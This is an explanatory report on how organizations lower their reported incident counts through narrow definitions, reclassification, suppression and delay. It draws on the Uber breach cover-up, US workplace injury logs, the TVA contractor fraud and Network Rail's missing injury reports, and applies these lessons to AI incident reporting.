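# How regulated organizations game incident definitions and reporting counts, and what this means for AI incident reporting

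## How an incident count can fall while incidents do not

Regulators in many industries learn about danger mainly from the organizations they regulate. Employers log injuries, hospitals report infections, operators of self-driving cars report crashes, and a few recent laws require AI developers to report certain failures of their systems. Self-reporting means regulators don't have to monitor everything themselves, but it also gives each organization control over a number that outsiders will use to judge it. In this report, gaming means lowering that number by changing what people see, how they classify it or what they report, rather than by preventing incidents.

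Uber's handling of a 2016 data breach is a well-documented example. That autumn, hackers stole records on about 57 million users of the ride-hailing company, along with about 600,000 driver's license numbers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber over a smaller breach in 2014 and had demanded information about any other unauthorized access to user data. Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, and his staff did not report the new theft. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025) recounts that Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that recast the hack as "research" under its bug bounty program, which rewarded outsiders for finding security flaws. The FTC did not learn of the breach until November 2017.

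A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the prosecutors' release *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*. The appeals court upheld the conviction and rejected the argument that the agreement had made the hackers' access lawful after the fact. Sullivan then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) lists his petition for the justices' conference of June 25, 2026.

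A *reportable incident* is an event that a rule obliges an organization to record or to report to an authority. The *reporting threshold* is the severity, cost or type of event that makes reporting mandatory. The *incident count* is the number, or rate, of reportable incidents that an organization states for a period. An organization can therefore state a count of zero for a period in which incidents happened, if each one either fell below the threshold or was left out of the count.

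### From event to count

There are six such steps, and each offers at least one way to lose an event.

| Stage | What has to happen | What lowers the count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticed | A person or a monitor picks up the event | Not looking |
| Recognised | Someone sees that a reporting rule may cover it | Narrowing the rule's definition |
| Classified | Staff give it a type, a severity and a responsible party | Reclassification; blaming another party |
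| Recorded | An entry goes into a log | Suppression; merging several events into one |
| Reported | The organization tells the authority | Delay |
| Published | Outsiders get to read about it | A bare description |

An incident is counted only if the organization learns of it. Uber learned of the 2016 theft because the hackers emailed Sullivan to demand money. Learning of an incident from a person is not unusual. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company with few monitors and no good channel for complaints will have a low count without lying. It may also gain time, because many reporting deadlines run on a *discovery clock*, which starts when the organization learns of an event, not when the event happens.

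Someone then has to **recognise** that the event meets the rule's definition, and definitions leave room for interpretation. Sidhu and colleagues compare several definitions for AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm", while the definitions of the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries) and the EU's AI Act rest mainly on harm that has already occurred. A developer that uses the narrower kind for its own statistics leaves out every near miss without breaking any rule. Its lawyers have further room to interpret words such as "serious".

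**Classified.** An organization can reclassify an event into a category that is not reportable or does not count against it, as Uber did with the bug bounty label. It can get the same result by acknowledging the incident but blaming a contractor, customer or user. AI systems make this easier because evidence of a failure is often scattered among the developer, a cloud provider and the companies that build products on the model. Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of them can see all of it. Each can truthfully say that it saw only a part, and then easily argue that the event belongs in someone else's report.

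Suppression is pressure or reward that stops an event from being reported or recorded at all. Sullivan, then Uber's chief security officer, told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", and people outside the security group were to be told that "this investigation does not exist", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California in *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. Suppression can also happen earlier and more quietly. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* that the first step in reporting a workplace injury is the injured worker's own report. If pressure stops the worker from making that report, the injury log that American employers keep has no entry for anyone to falsify.

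Merging depends on the *unit of count*, the rule that decides whether many connected acts make one incident or several. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. But a few of the 2025 entries covered very large numbers of conversations. When the researchers estimated the harms behind the entries, they got two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nobody was gaming the count, yet the choice of unit changed the result by a factor of several hundred or more. An organization free to choose its own unit is likely to notice that merging incidents lowers its count.

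**Reported.** A late report can miss the period that a count covers or the decision that the count was meant to inform. The FTC had accepted a consent agreement with Uber before it learned of the 2016 theft. It then withdrew its acceptance, revised its complaint and drew up a new agreement with additional reporting duties. If the FTC had learned of the theft a few years later, the weaker terms would presumably have stayed in force until then.

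Publishing only a bare description of an incident keeps it in the count but leaves out whatever would worry a reader. When Uber's new chief executive asked what had happened in 2016, Sullivan edited a subordinate's draft summary to remove the facts that the hackers had taken personal information and that there was a lot of it. If the public count covers only serious events, an incident reported this way may not be counted. There are also good reasons to limit detail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, recommends that standardized reports avoid narrative text and use coarse categories to protect privacy. Much the same format would also suit an organization with something to hide.

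### Real improvement, honest undercount or gaming

Suppose an organization reports 100 incidents one year and 60 the next. Readers cannot tell from the count alone why it fell. The organization may have become safer. It may have an *honest undercount*, meaning that reports are missing because of confusion, workload or events nobody noticed, with no intent to lower the number. Or it may be gaming the count.

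Exposure needs checking before any of these. Mengesha and colleagues stress that a raw count mixes together how readily people report, how much a system is used, and how often each use does harm. If the organization did 40% less business, an unchanged rate of harm would reduce 100 incidents to 60. If its business doubled, 60 reports would mean a 70% drop in the rate per unit of business, which could be a remarkable achievement or a reason to examine the count more closely.

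The next most useful evidence is a *second-source check*, which compares the organization's reports with records it does not control. In *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness*, Marcum, Chin and colleagues (2017) cite estimates that the main American survey of employers misses 20% to 70% of the cases in workers' compensation data, which come from the insurance system that pays injured employees. They add that compensation data are also incomplete, so the true gap is probably wider.

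Two incomplete lists of injuries can be used to estimate the total. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden*, did this with the national injury register and an insurance company's records, using a technique called capture–recapture. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the register holds 600 injuries, the insurer's records hold 500, and 400 appear in both. The register therefore includes 80% of the insurer's cases. If it also includes 80% of all injuries, the total is 750, and 50 injuries are on neither list. The calculation assumes that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. A manager who persuades an injured worker not to tell anyone breaks that assumption, because the case is then missing from both lists and the estimate comes out too low.

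If the independent records fall along with the organization's own count, real improvement is the likely explanation. If they hold steady while the count drops, reports have gone missing, though this does not yet show that anyone meant them to. Intent tends to leave its mark in *which* reports are missing. Overworked or confused staff lose cases somewhat at random, wrongly include a few that they could have left out, and do neither more often because a bonus is at stake. Gaming follows the incentive:

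- The drop begins when a penalty, a bonus or a public ranking begins.
- Events pile up just below the reporting threshold.
- A neighbouring category that does not count grows by about as much as the reportable one shrinks.
- Deaths and other events that are hard to hide stay level while minor ones vanish.

None of these patterns proves that an organization is gaming its count. A new penalty can make an organization safer, and a change in a form can move cases between categories without any bad intent. Internal messages like those at Uber do prove gaming, but outsiders usually see them only after a prosecution or a leak. I also doubt that any statistical pattern can separate suppression from honest undercounting, because the case is missing from the log whether the worker kept quiet out of fear of the supervisor or because the injury seemed trivial.

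For AI, there are few good independent sources for checking developers' incident reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes that governments support independent incident databases to cross-check industry reports. Existing databases draw largely on news coverage, and Mengesha and colleagues find that such databases capture only a fraction of harms and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. They can therefore reveal incidents missing from a developer's report, but the absence of an entry is weak evidence that no incident occurred. *Deviant Machines* (2026) uses the criminological term "dark figure" for incidents that never reach the record, and treats this gap as built into any record that consists of what developers choose to disclose.

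### When reporting pays

Why would an organization game its count, given the trouble Uber's concealment caused? The standard economic treatment is by Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model a party that has caused harm can report it and pay a sanction *r* for certain. Or it can keep quiet, in which case the authority finds out with probability *p* and imposes a larger sanction *s*. A party that weighs only expected cost reports if and only if

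*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

Reporting has to cost no more than the chance of exposure times the cost of being caught hiding.

To illustrate the inequality with invented numbers, suppose reporting an incident costs a company 5 million and exposure after hiding it costs 20 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, hiding has an expected cost of 2 million, so the company hides the incident. If only that chance rises to 30%, the expected cost of hiding becomes 6 million, and the same company reports the same incident. The switch comes at 25%, where the two costs are equal.

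A regulator that cannot raise the chance of exposure can instead reduce what companies pay when they report. Kaplow and Shavell show that the necessary discount is *s*(1 − *p*), where *s* is the sanction for hiding an incident and *p* is the chance of exposure. With a sanction of 20 million and a 10% chance of exposure, the discount must be 18 million, so a company that reports should pay no more than 2 million. The 5 million in the example was already a 75% discount, but that was not enough. They observe that in practice the reduction for reporting is often modest even where detection is far from certain. In the model, a discount of the right size does not weaken deterrence, because a company that expected to lose 2 million by hiding an incident now loses 2 million by reporting it and has as much reason as before to avoid it.

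The regulator controls only part of *r*. Say that 2 million of the 5 million is the fine for a reported incident, and the other 3 million is lost customers, lawsuits and bad press. If the regulator waives the entire fine, reporting costs 3 million, but hiding at a 10% chance of exposure still costs 2 million, so the company still hides. The waiver lowers the switching point from 25% to 15%, but can't lower it further, because customers, investors and journalists impose the remaining cost, which the regulator can't waive. Confidential reporting would reduce that cost, but it would also keep the public uninformed.

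A large share of AI developers' incidents may be beyond the regulator's reach. *Beyond Predictable Paths* names the fear of exposing intellectual property as a cause of under-reporting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, describes how companies bury the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and cites signs of this in cyber insurance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) expects reporting systems to work better where those who report share an interest in doing so, or where the law gives them incentives such as safe harbors, which protect them from certain penalties.

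The model assigns the same cost to every form of hiding, so I think it understates the appeal of the subtler methods in the table. If the regulator finds out, a company that read the definition narrowly can plead good faith, while one that destroyed a record has little defense. Suppose the plea cuts the cost of exposure from 20 million to 8 million. At a 30% chance of exposure, the narrow reading has an expected cost of 2.4 million, compared with 5 million for reporting. Reclassification is then cheaper than reporting, even though outright concealment was not at the same odds. The plea can fail, as it did in Sullivan's case, where the paperwork became evidence.

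The costs in the inequality are also those of whoever makes the decision, and they may differ from the company's. Sullivan had testified to the FTC about Uber's data security ten days before the hackers wrote to him, so disclosure threatened him personally. The new chief executive who arrived in 2017 had given no such testimony, and under him Uber disclosed the theft.

No setting of *r*, *p* and *s* helps when an organization does not know that it has something to report. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Such a firm undercounts honestly, and heavier penalties for hiding will not make it report unless they also push it to find out what it is handling.

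Undercounting matters more when lawmakers plan to base later rules on incident counts, because a low count will then look like evidence that light rules are enough. Such a plan also gives each organization another reason to keep its count low, since every report it files could help justify a stricter rule.

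## Workplace injury logs in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety law, relies on injury logs kept by employers. Its reporting threshold is so detailed that it names a brand of adhesive strip, which leaves little room to argue over definitions. But an employer can still lower its count without falsifying any entry, by changing how injured workers are treated.

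The logs leave out many workers because employers with ten or fewer workers, and many employers in low-hazard industries, are exempt from keeping them. The Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) estimated that about 17% of private-sector worksites had to keep logs. Those worksites employed about 53 million people, a little under half of the private-sector workers OSHA covered.

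OSHA calls an injury that belongs in the log *recordable*. The employer must enter it within seven days of learning about it, add up the year's cases on a summary form, and keep these records for five years. Every employer, even one exempt from keeping the log, must also notify OSHA of a death within 8 hours, and of an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours.

### First aid or medical treatment

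The federal rule, published online in the eCFR as *General recording criteria*, requires employers to record a work-related injury that leads to death, days away from work, restricted duties, transfer to another job, loss of consciousness, or medical treatment beyond first aid. They must also record a few diagnoses, such as a broken bone or a punctured eardrum, whatever happens afterwards. Whether they must record a minor injury that doesn't keep anyone from their normal work therefore depends on how it is treated.

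OSHA defines first aid as a list of 14 treatments. Any other treatment counts as medical treatment, whether a doctor or a coworker provides it.

| Problem | First aid, not recorded | Medical treatment, recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut | Butterfly bandage or Steri-Strip | Stitches, staples or glue |
| Pain | Over-the-counter drug at its normal strength | The same drug, if a doctor recommends prescription strength |
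| Sprain | Elastic bandage | Rigid device that immobilizes the joint |
| Sore muscles | Massage | Physical therapy or chiropractic treatment |

Suppose a warehouse worker cuts her forearm with a box knife. The site nurse cleans the wound, closes it with Steri-Strips and sends her back to her usual job. The injury does not go in the log. If the nurse instead sends her to a doctor who puts in four stitches, the employer must record the injury, even though the cut is the same and she is back at her usual job the next morning. She missed at most the rest of her shift, and the day of the injury never counts as a day away. The employer must also record the injury if the doctor recommends stitches and she refuses them.

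A consultant asked OSHA about Clozex and ZipStitch, two newer products for closing small cuts that are sold over the counter and need no special training. OSHA (2019) replied that they count as medical treatment because they are wound-closing devices and aren't on its list of first-aid treatments. Using a ZipStitch instead of a Steri-Strip on the same cut therefore makes the injury recordable. OSHA originally classed strips as first aid because they take little or no training to apply, while stitches take a lot and usually go on more serious wounds. The agency can add to the list only through formal rulemaking, not by letter.

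Treatment is often a fair stand-in for severity, since deep cuts tend to get stitches. But an employer has much more influence over how a cut is treated than over how deep it is. If the employer steers workers toward wound-closure strips instead of stitches, its injury count falls without any false entries, so an auditor will find that the log matches the nurse's notes.

Employers also have some discretion in how they record time off and restricted duties. When two or more doctors disagree about whether a worker should stay home or avoid certain tasks, the employer may decide which recommendation is the most authoritative and record the case accordingly. This is a sensible way to settle a real disagreement, but it also gives an employer that dislikes the first opinion a reason to seek a second.

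### What a low rate is worth

To compare sites of different sizes, OSHA turns cases into rates. One common rate covers injuries that led to days away, restricted duties or a job transfer:

rate = cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is roughly the number of hours that 100 full-time workers put in over a year, so at a site of that size each case adds one point to the rate. Five cases give a rate of 5.0 and four give 4.0. Twice the national average was 4.2 when GAO did its study, so reclassifying one injury can move an employer of this size from above that line to below it.

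OSHA uses the rates to choose where to send inspectors. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) describes a program called Site-Specific Targeting, which selects mostly from establishments with high reported rates, at random. OSHA also selects some establishments that filed no data and some whose rates are suspiciously low for their industry. This is a reasonable defense against gaming, but a weak one because OSHA inspects few workplaces. In fiscal year 2019 it made 33,393 inspections of every kind, for about 8 million workplaces.

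Money may matter more. Researchers and labor representatives told GAO in 2009 that employers fear higher premiums for workers' compensation insurance. In construction and some other industries, a high rate can also hurt a company's chances when it bids for work. Some businesses hire independent contractors partly to avoid recording injuries at all, because they don't have to log those of self-employed people. (They do if they supervise a contractor's employee day to day.)

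OSHA, which is responsible for checking injury counts, also looks better when they fall. GAO noted that Labor Department officials often cited the long decline in reported injuries as evidence that OSHA's programs were working. OSHA officials attributed the decline to safer workplaces and the loss of manufacturing jobs, and pointed to similar declines abroad. Those explanations may well be right.

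### What GAO found when it checked the checkers

Each year OSHA audited the records of about 250 worksites, chosen to represent roughly 130,000 in high-hazard industries. At that rate, an average worksite would be audited once every 520 years. Eastern Research Group, a consulting firm, analyzed the audits of employers' 2003–2005 records and found that the records were more than 90% accurate.

GAO reviewed the same 753 audits and interviewed 19 inspectors who had done such audits. Inspectors compared the log with medical files, accident reports, absence records and compensation records, but the employer supplied all of these. Interviews with workers were the only source the employer did not supply, and OSHA made them optional. Inspectors interviewed workers in about half of the audits, and in 72% of those they interviewed fewer than the recommended number.

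The audits also came about two years after the injuries. An inspector might ask in the autumn of 2009 about an injury from January 2007, and by then the worker may have left the company or forgotten the details. Several inspectors said that they rarely learned of unrecorded injuries this way. The 90% figure therefore shows that logs mostly matched the employers' other paperwork, but it is weak evidence about injuries missing from that paperwork too.

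GAO surveyed a random sample of doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialize in occupational health and treat injured workers. Of 1,131 practitioners, 504 (45%) completed the questionnaire. The estimates have a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points.

More than a third of these practitioners said that company officials or workers had asked them for treatment that would keep an injury out of the log but was not enough to treat it properly. Even more had felt pressure to play down injuries, 53% from company officials and 47% from workers. One practitioner described a manager who took an injured worker from provider to provider until one certified that first aid was enough.

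Fear also kept some cases from reaching a practitioner. In the survey, 67% of respondents had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury, and 46% thought this fear affected the accuracy of the logs at least a little. The same share, 67%, knew of worksites that required a drug test after any reported injury, even when no one suspected drug use. Such a test can be a safety measure, but it also gives workers a reason not to report a minor problem such as a sore back.

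These percentages are shares of practitioners, not of injuries. A practitioner who received one improper request in 2008 counts the same as one who received fifty, and most respondents had treated more than 100 workers that year. When asked about the effect, 44% said the pressure had at least a minor impact on whether injuries were recorded accurately, and 15% called the impact major. Practitioners who had felt pressure may also have been more willing to answer the survey. GAO phoned people who hadn't responded to check for this and found little sign of it, but only 14 of them answered any of its key questions.

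OSHA accepted all four of GAO's recommendations and carried out three. GAO's follow-up to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) lists the other, on worker interviews, as "Closed – Not Implemented". A special enforcement program on recordkeeping did require interviews, but inspectors didn't have to find substitutes for unavailable workers, and the program expired in February 2012.

### Walter Cardin and the Tennessee Valley Authority

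The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, runs three nuclear plants in Tennessee and Alabama. In 2002 it hired Stone & Webster Construction, a subsidiary of the Shaw Group, for maintenance and other work at the plants. The contract promised bonuses if injuries, as defined by OSHA, stayed below set levels, so a cut that needed stitches could cost the contractor a bonus.

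Stone & Webster hired Walter Cardin as a medical case manager in March 2003. According to Judge Alarcón (2014) in *United States v. Cardin*, he treated injured workers on site, documented their injuries and recommended whether each one was recordable. He started at one plant and later covered all three.

The prosecution presented evidence of more than 80 injuries that Cardin had not properly recorded, including broken bones, torn ligaments and hernias. Under the rule, a broken bone that happened at work is always recordable, regardless of how it was treated. According to ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, Cardin labeled injuries as non-recordable, as involving no lost time or as unrelated to work when they threatened the bonuses. Prosecutors said he also lied about how injuries happened and how serious they were. Some workers testified that they received proper medical treatment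 late or not at all.

Cardin argued that he had followed company practice. He testified that he was only the first of three tiers that evaluated injuries, and that his superiors were responsible for the errors. On appeal he conceded that all or nearly all of the injuries were recordable but maintained that he had only made mistakes. He also pointed out that he had gained nothing directly, since the bonuses went to his employer.

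At trial, the Shaw Group safety manager denied knowing that the bonuses depended on his classifications. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Tennessee, in *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013), reports that investigators had found this information in emails he had sent and in documents in his desk drawers. A jury convicted him in November 2012 of eight counts of major fraud against the United States. The judge found that he had testified falsely and in April 2013 sentenced him to 78 months in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction and the sentence.

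Cardin's false injury rates brought the Shaw Group more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses. *Shaw Group To Pay $6 Million For Unit's Improper Records*, in the construction magazine ENR, reports that the contractor settled with the government for $6.2 million without admitting wrongdoing and accepted two years of monitoring by TVA's inspector general. If the settlement had been the contractor's only cost, the false bonuses would have paid off, on average, whenever the chance of exposure was below about 40%. Legal fees and a damaged reputation presumably lowered that threshold. The jury ruled on Cardin's intent without needing to rule on his superiors'.

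TVA's inspector general spent six years on the case, reviewed more than 500,000 documents and interviewed hundreds of witnesses. Almost 40 injured workers testified, providing a kind of evidence that OSHA's routine audits often lacked. Prosecutors could also bring a charge that would be unavailable in most cases, because the fraud statute applies only to federal contracts worth at least $1 million.

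### Company clinics and prizes for injury-free work

Cardin both treated injuries and recommended how to classify them. Any employer with an on-site clinic can end up with a similar arrangement without intending to. Clinics give workers help within minutes, and much of the care workers need really is first aid. Having a clinic doesn't change which injuries are recordable, because OSHA considers the treatment, regardless of who gives it.

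The risk of underrecording arises when clinic staff choose a treatment and decide whether to send the worker to an outside doctor. A nurse who knows that stitches will add an injury to the month's count has a reason to try adhesive strips first. An outside doctor usually sends someone a bill, which leaves a record the employer doesn't control, but treatment on site may be recorded only in the company's own notes. GAO's survey covered occupational health practitioners in general, so it can't show whether the pressure is worse in company clinics.

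Comparing similar cuts treated inside and outside the company could show whether its clinic chooses treatments partly to keep injuries off the log. If the clinic uses far more strips than outside doctors do, and its patients often need stitches elsewhere a day later, it is probably doing so. If its patients heal just as well, the outside doctors may simply be quicker to stitch.

Many employers also reward workers for staying injury-free, with prizes for a crew or site that has few recordable injuries. Half of the practitioners in GAO's survey knew of such schemes at worksites they served. While 72% said the schemes motivate people to work safely, more than three-quarters believed that workers sometimes avoid reporting injuries because of them, so many practitioners held both views.

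The prizes discourage reporting partly because a report also costs coworkers money. If everyone on a crew of 50 gets $200 for a quarter without a recordable injury, a worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $200 and costs her colleagues another $9,800. She may keep quiet even if no manager asks her to, and her employer can truthfully say that it never told anyone to hide an injury. A prize for reporting hazards or finishing safety training wouldn't give her this reason to hide one.

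GAO found that 61% of practitioners whom workers had pressed to play down injuries knew of a prize scheme at a site they served, compared with 41% of those who had felt no such pressure. This is consistent with prizes causing suppression but doesn't prove it, because large industrial sites may have both more prize schemes and more injuries to argue over. In 2009 OSHA had no official policy on the schemes, though an official said the agency could act against inaccurate reporting.

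The TVA contract was a prize scheme for a whole company, much like the bonuses tied to injury rates in British rail. A prize for a crew gives an injured worker a reason to stay silent, and the employer may never learn of a case it should record. When the prize goes to the company, managers instead have a reason to relabel injuries they already know about, which at least leaves medical records for an investigator to find.

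### How much confusion can explain

The rule is easy to get wrong. Someone could reasonably mistake a ZipStitch, which pharmacies sell, for first aid. Nearly all of the inspectors GAO interviewed said that record-keepers' poor understanding of the rules made the data less accurate, and 41% of the practitioners agreed that company officials' misreadings had some effect. A common mistake is to think that an injury belongs in the log only if it qualifies for workers' compensation. The two systems have different criteria, so a careful but misinformed clerk will keep leaving out recordable cases. Some of the people GAO interviewed thought that small companies probably do worse because they have less money for training. Illnesses that take years to develop also go unrecorded, because it is hard to prove that work caused them.

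OSHA's audits give a rough idea of how many cases record-keepers leave out of the log through confusion. A confused record-keeper has no reason to remove the doctor's note or the accident report from the files, so an auditor with access to those files should find the missing case. Since the audits found accuracy above 90%, errors of this kind probably affected no more than about a tenth of the recordable cases at the sites OSHA audited.

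The gap in the national figures looks larger. Marcum and colleagues cite estimates that the main employer survey misses 20% to 70% of workers' compensation cases. If the audited sites were typical, misread rules could explain about half of the gap at 20% and about a seventh at 70%. The sites probably weren't typical, because the audits covered only high-hazard workplaces, generally with at least 40 workers, and missed the small companies where confusion may be worst.

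The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the employer survey, traced some of the remaining mismatch to other innocent causes. Some claims entered the compensation system after the year had ended, and some compensated cases involved no days away from work. The rest could be deliberate misclassification, confusion the audits could not detect, or both. GAO did not quantify each cause.

Workers who are afraid to report an injury probably don't file a compensation claim either, so their injuries would be missing from both the logs and the claims data. They would add to the total undercount but wouldn't explain the gap between the two sources.

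Intent is just as hard to judge in a single company. Cardin's errors all lowered the count, but prosecutors chose which injuries to present, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of intent. The documents linking the injury rates to the bonuses, which he claimed not to know about, were much stronger evidence that the undercount was deliberate.

### Six months to issue a citation

The law gives OSHA six months from a violation to cite an employer. For decades, OSHA read the law to mean that a missing entry in an injury log was a violation that continued every day the employer had to keep the log. Employers must keep logs for five years, so under this reading OSHA could cite an omission up to about five and a half years later.

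Volks Constructors, which OSHA had cited in November 2006 over injuries going back to 2002, challenged that reading. On April 6, 2012, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed with the company. It held that the violation occurs once, on the last day for making the entry, and that the six months run from that day, which is seven days after the employer learns of the injury.

This left inspectors very little time. One OSHA manager told GAO that if inspectors find an unrecorded injury from four months ago and need three months to inspect and issue a citation, they are too late. The audits GAO had criticized in 2009 took place about two years after the injuries, so they could no longer lead to a citation for a missing entry.

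Annual filing has the same problem. Employers now submit their summaries by March 2 of the following year. By then, the time limit has passed for OSHA to cite a failure to record an injury that the employer learned of before late August, which rules out citations for most of the year's injuries.

Citations fell after the ruling. OSHA cited 35,751 recordkeeping violations in fiscal years 2005 to 2019, 65% of them in the seven and a half years before the ruling and 35% in the seven and a half years after. The number of inspections with five or more such violations fell from 454 to 29.

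The ruling may not explain the whole decline in recordkeeping citations. OSHA's special program on recordkeeping began in October 2009 and expired less than two months before the ruling. Inspections with at least one recordkeeping citation had peaked in fiscal year 2010, while the program was running. The ruling seems a better explanation for the collapse in multiple violations, since an inspector looking at five years of logs can now cite only omissions from the last few months. Total citations later recovered somewhat, largely because OSHA widened its rule on reporting severe injuries in 2015, which meant employers could be cited for missing more kinds of reports. Until then, an employer had to report hospital admissions only if three or more workers were admitted.

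In December 2016, OSHA tried to undo the ruling by issuing a rule that made recording a continuing duty for the full five years. Congress overturned the rule in April 2017, before OSHA had enforced it. Officials told GAO that the court's decision doesn't bind states that run their own workplace safety agencies. At the time, 21 states had such agencies covering private employers.

Many employers, meanwhile, filed nothing. Since 2017 OSHA has required certain establishments to submit their annual summaries electronically, even if they had no injuries. GAO used Census data to estimate how many establishments the requirement covered and compared that with the filings:

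| Year of the data | Establishments covered | With a filing | Without a filing | Share with a filing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 451,000 | 159,000 | 292,000 | 35% |
| 2017 | 454,000 | 189,000 | 265,000 | 42% |
| 2018 | 459,000 | 212,000 | 247,000 | 46% |

The estimates are rough, and GAO warned that they can't establish who broke the law. GAO also had to exclude about 90,000 filings over the three years for technical reasons, such as a missing industry code. Even if all of them came from covered establishments, the combined share would still be only about 48%.

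Much of the failure to file may be innocent. The requirement was new, and the share of employers filing would be expected to rise each year, as it did, while more of them heard about it. But employers risked little by ignoring it. In 2019 OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers that might have failed to file and mailed reminder postcards to about 27,000 of them. Between December 2017 and September 2019 it cited 255 employers. Filing an honest summary, on the other hand, could put an employer with a bad record on OSHA's inspection list.

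### The rules in 2025 and 2026

OSHA now collects more detail than it did when GAO wrote its second report. In 2019 the agency had dropped a requirement, which it never enforced, for large establishments to submit their full logs and incident reports. OSHA (2022) then proposed to collect them from establishments with 100 or more employees in designated industries. Such employers had to file both by March 2, 2026 (Solomon, *Fast-Approaching Deadline*, 2026). Individual cases are harder to game than annual totals. For instance, an analyst can see that a plant reports amputations but hardly any lesser hand injuries, which would be odd if the plant recorded all its injuries.

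In July 2025, OSHA withdrew a plan to add a separate column to the log for musculoskeletal disorders, such as strains from lifting. Employers' duties to record these injuries stayed the same, according to the legal news site Mondaq (2025), but the log will not show a separate total for them.

In July 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled that OSHA has no authority to make employers record mental illnesses, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses*. After a 2021 incident at an Exxon Mobil refinery, several healthcare providers diagnosed an employee with post-traumatic stress disorder. Exxon left the case out of its log, relying on another provider's review, which concluded that the employee did not have the disorder from work. OSHA cited the company and fined it $691.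 The court read "illnesses" in the 1970 law to mean physical ones. It threw out the rule as well as the fine, so OSHA probably can't enforce the rule anywhere in the country.

Recorded illnesses could now fall even if workers get no healthier and no employer games its log, so comparisons of 2027 with 2025 will have to account for the change. The $691 fine is so small that it alone would hardly persuade a company to record a case it would rather leave out.

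Some lawyers see an opening for a larger challenge, arguing that the law's term "periodic reports" may not cover the duty to notify OSHA of deaths within 8 hours and of severe injuries within 24. The National Law Review's *5th Circuit May Have Opened Door to New Challenges* calls this a developing theory and stresses that employers must still comply. If the challenge succeeded, OSHA would lose prompt notice of the injuries that are hardest to hide. The filing problem also persists. In November 2026, the Labor Department's inspector general again pointed to missing employer injury data, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026).

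## Network Rail's missing injury reports, 2005 to 2010

Network Rail owns and runs Britain's railway tracks, signals and bridges. In April 2010 the Office of Rail Regulation (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, told the company that its staff and contractors were reporting oddly few moderate injuries for the number of severe ones, which suggested that some injuries were missing. ORR found this by comparing two totals the company had already reported, whereas OSHA's auditors looked for missing injuries in employers' files.

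Network Rail reviewed its records for the previous year and concluded that it had misclassified some injuries, but Railnews' *Network Rail under fire over 'lost' accidents* (2010) reported an allegation that as many as 2,500 minor injuries were missing from one year's statistics. The trade union Unite had data suggesting that contractors had failed to report about 700 incidents, according to SHP's *Network Rail's accident-reporting system under scrutiny* (2010). After talks with Unite, Network Rail's chairman asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), a rail industry body, to investigate. Its team held 81 interviews, opened a confidential reporting line and analyzed the injury data. RSSB published its findings in January 2011 as *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011).

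### More than three days off normal duties

The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 1995 (RIDDOR) required railway companies to notify ORR of deaths, major injuries such as amputations and most broken bones, and *over-three-day injuries*. These were lesser injuries that left someone unable to do the full range of their normal duties for more than three days in a row, counting weekends and holidays but not the day of the accident.

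Suppose a track worker sprains his wrist on a Monday. He comes back on Tuesday to answer phones at the depot, but he can't lift tools until the following week. His employer must report the injury even though he hasn't missed a shift, because the test is whether he can do his usual work.

Staff copied the number of days lost from Network Rail's accident form into the national safety database, which flagged an injury as reportable only if the number was above three. The sprained wrist would have gone in as zero days, even if everyone had filled in the form honestly. An injury just before a few rest days could go unflagged in the same way. Some managers also left out injuries to workers who already had a bad back or knee, although RIDDOR covers an old condition that an accident at work makes worse.

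Network Rail encouraged injured staff to return early on light duties, which can be good for them and which the government also promoted. But RSSB heard of workers who were paid to do this so that nobody would record an over-three-day injury, and the form doesn't distinguish these returns from the others.

### The ratio of moderate to severe injuries

A broken leg is much harder to hide than a sprain, because it usually means a hospital visit and weeks of absence. If a type of work produces moderate and severe injuries in a fairly steady proportion, a sharp fall in reports of only the moderate ones suggests that some reports are missing.

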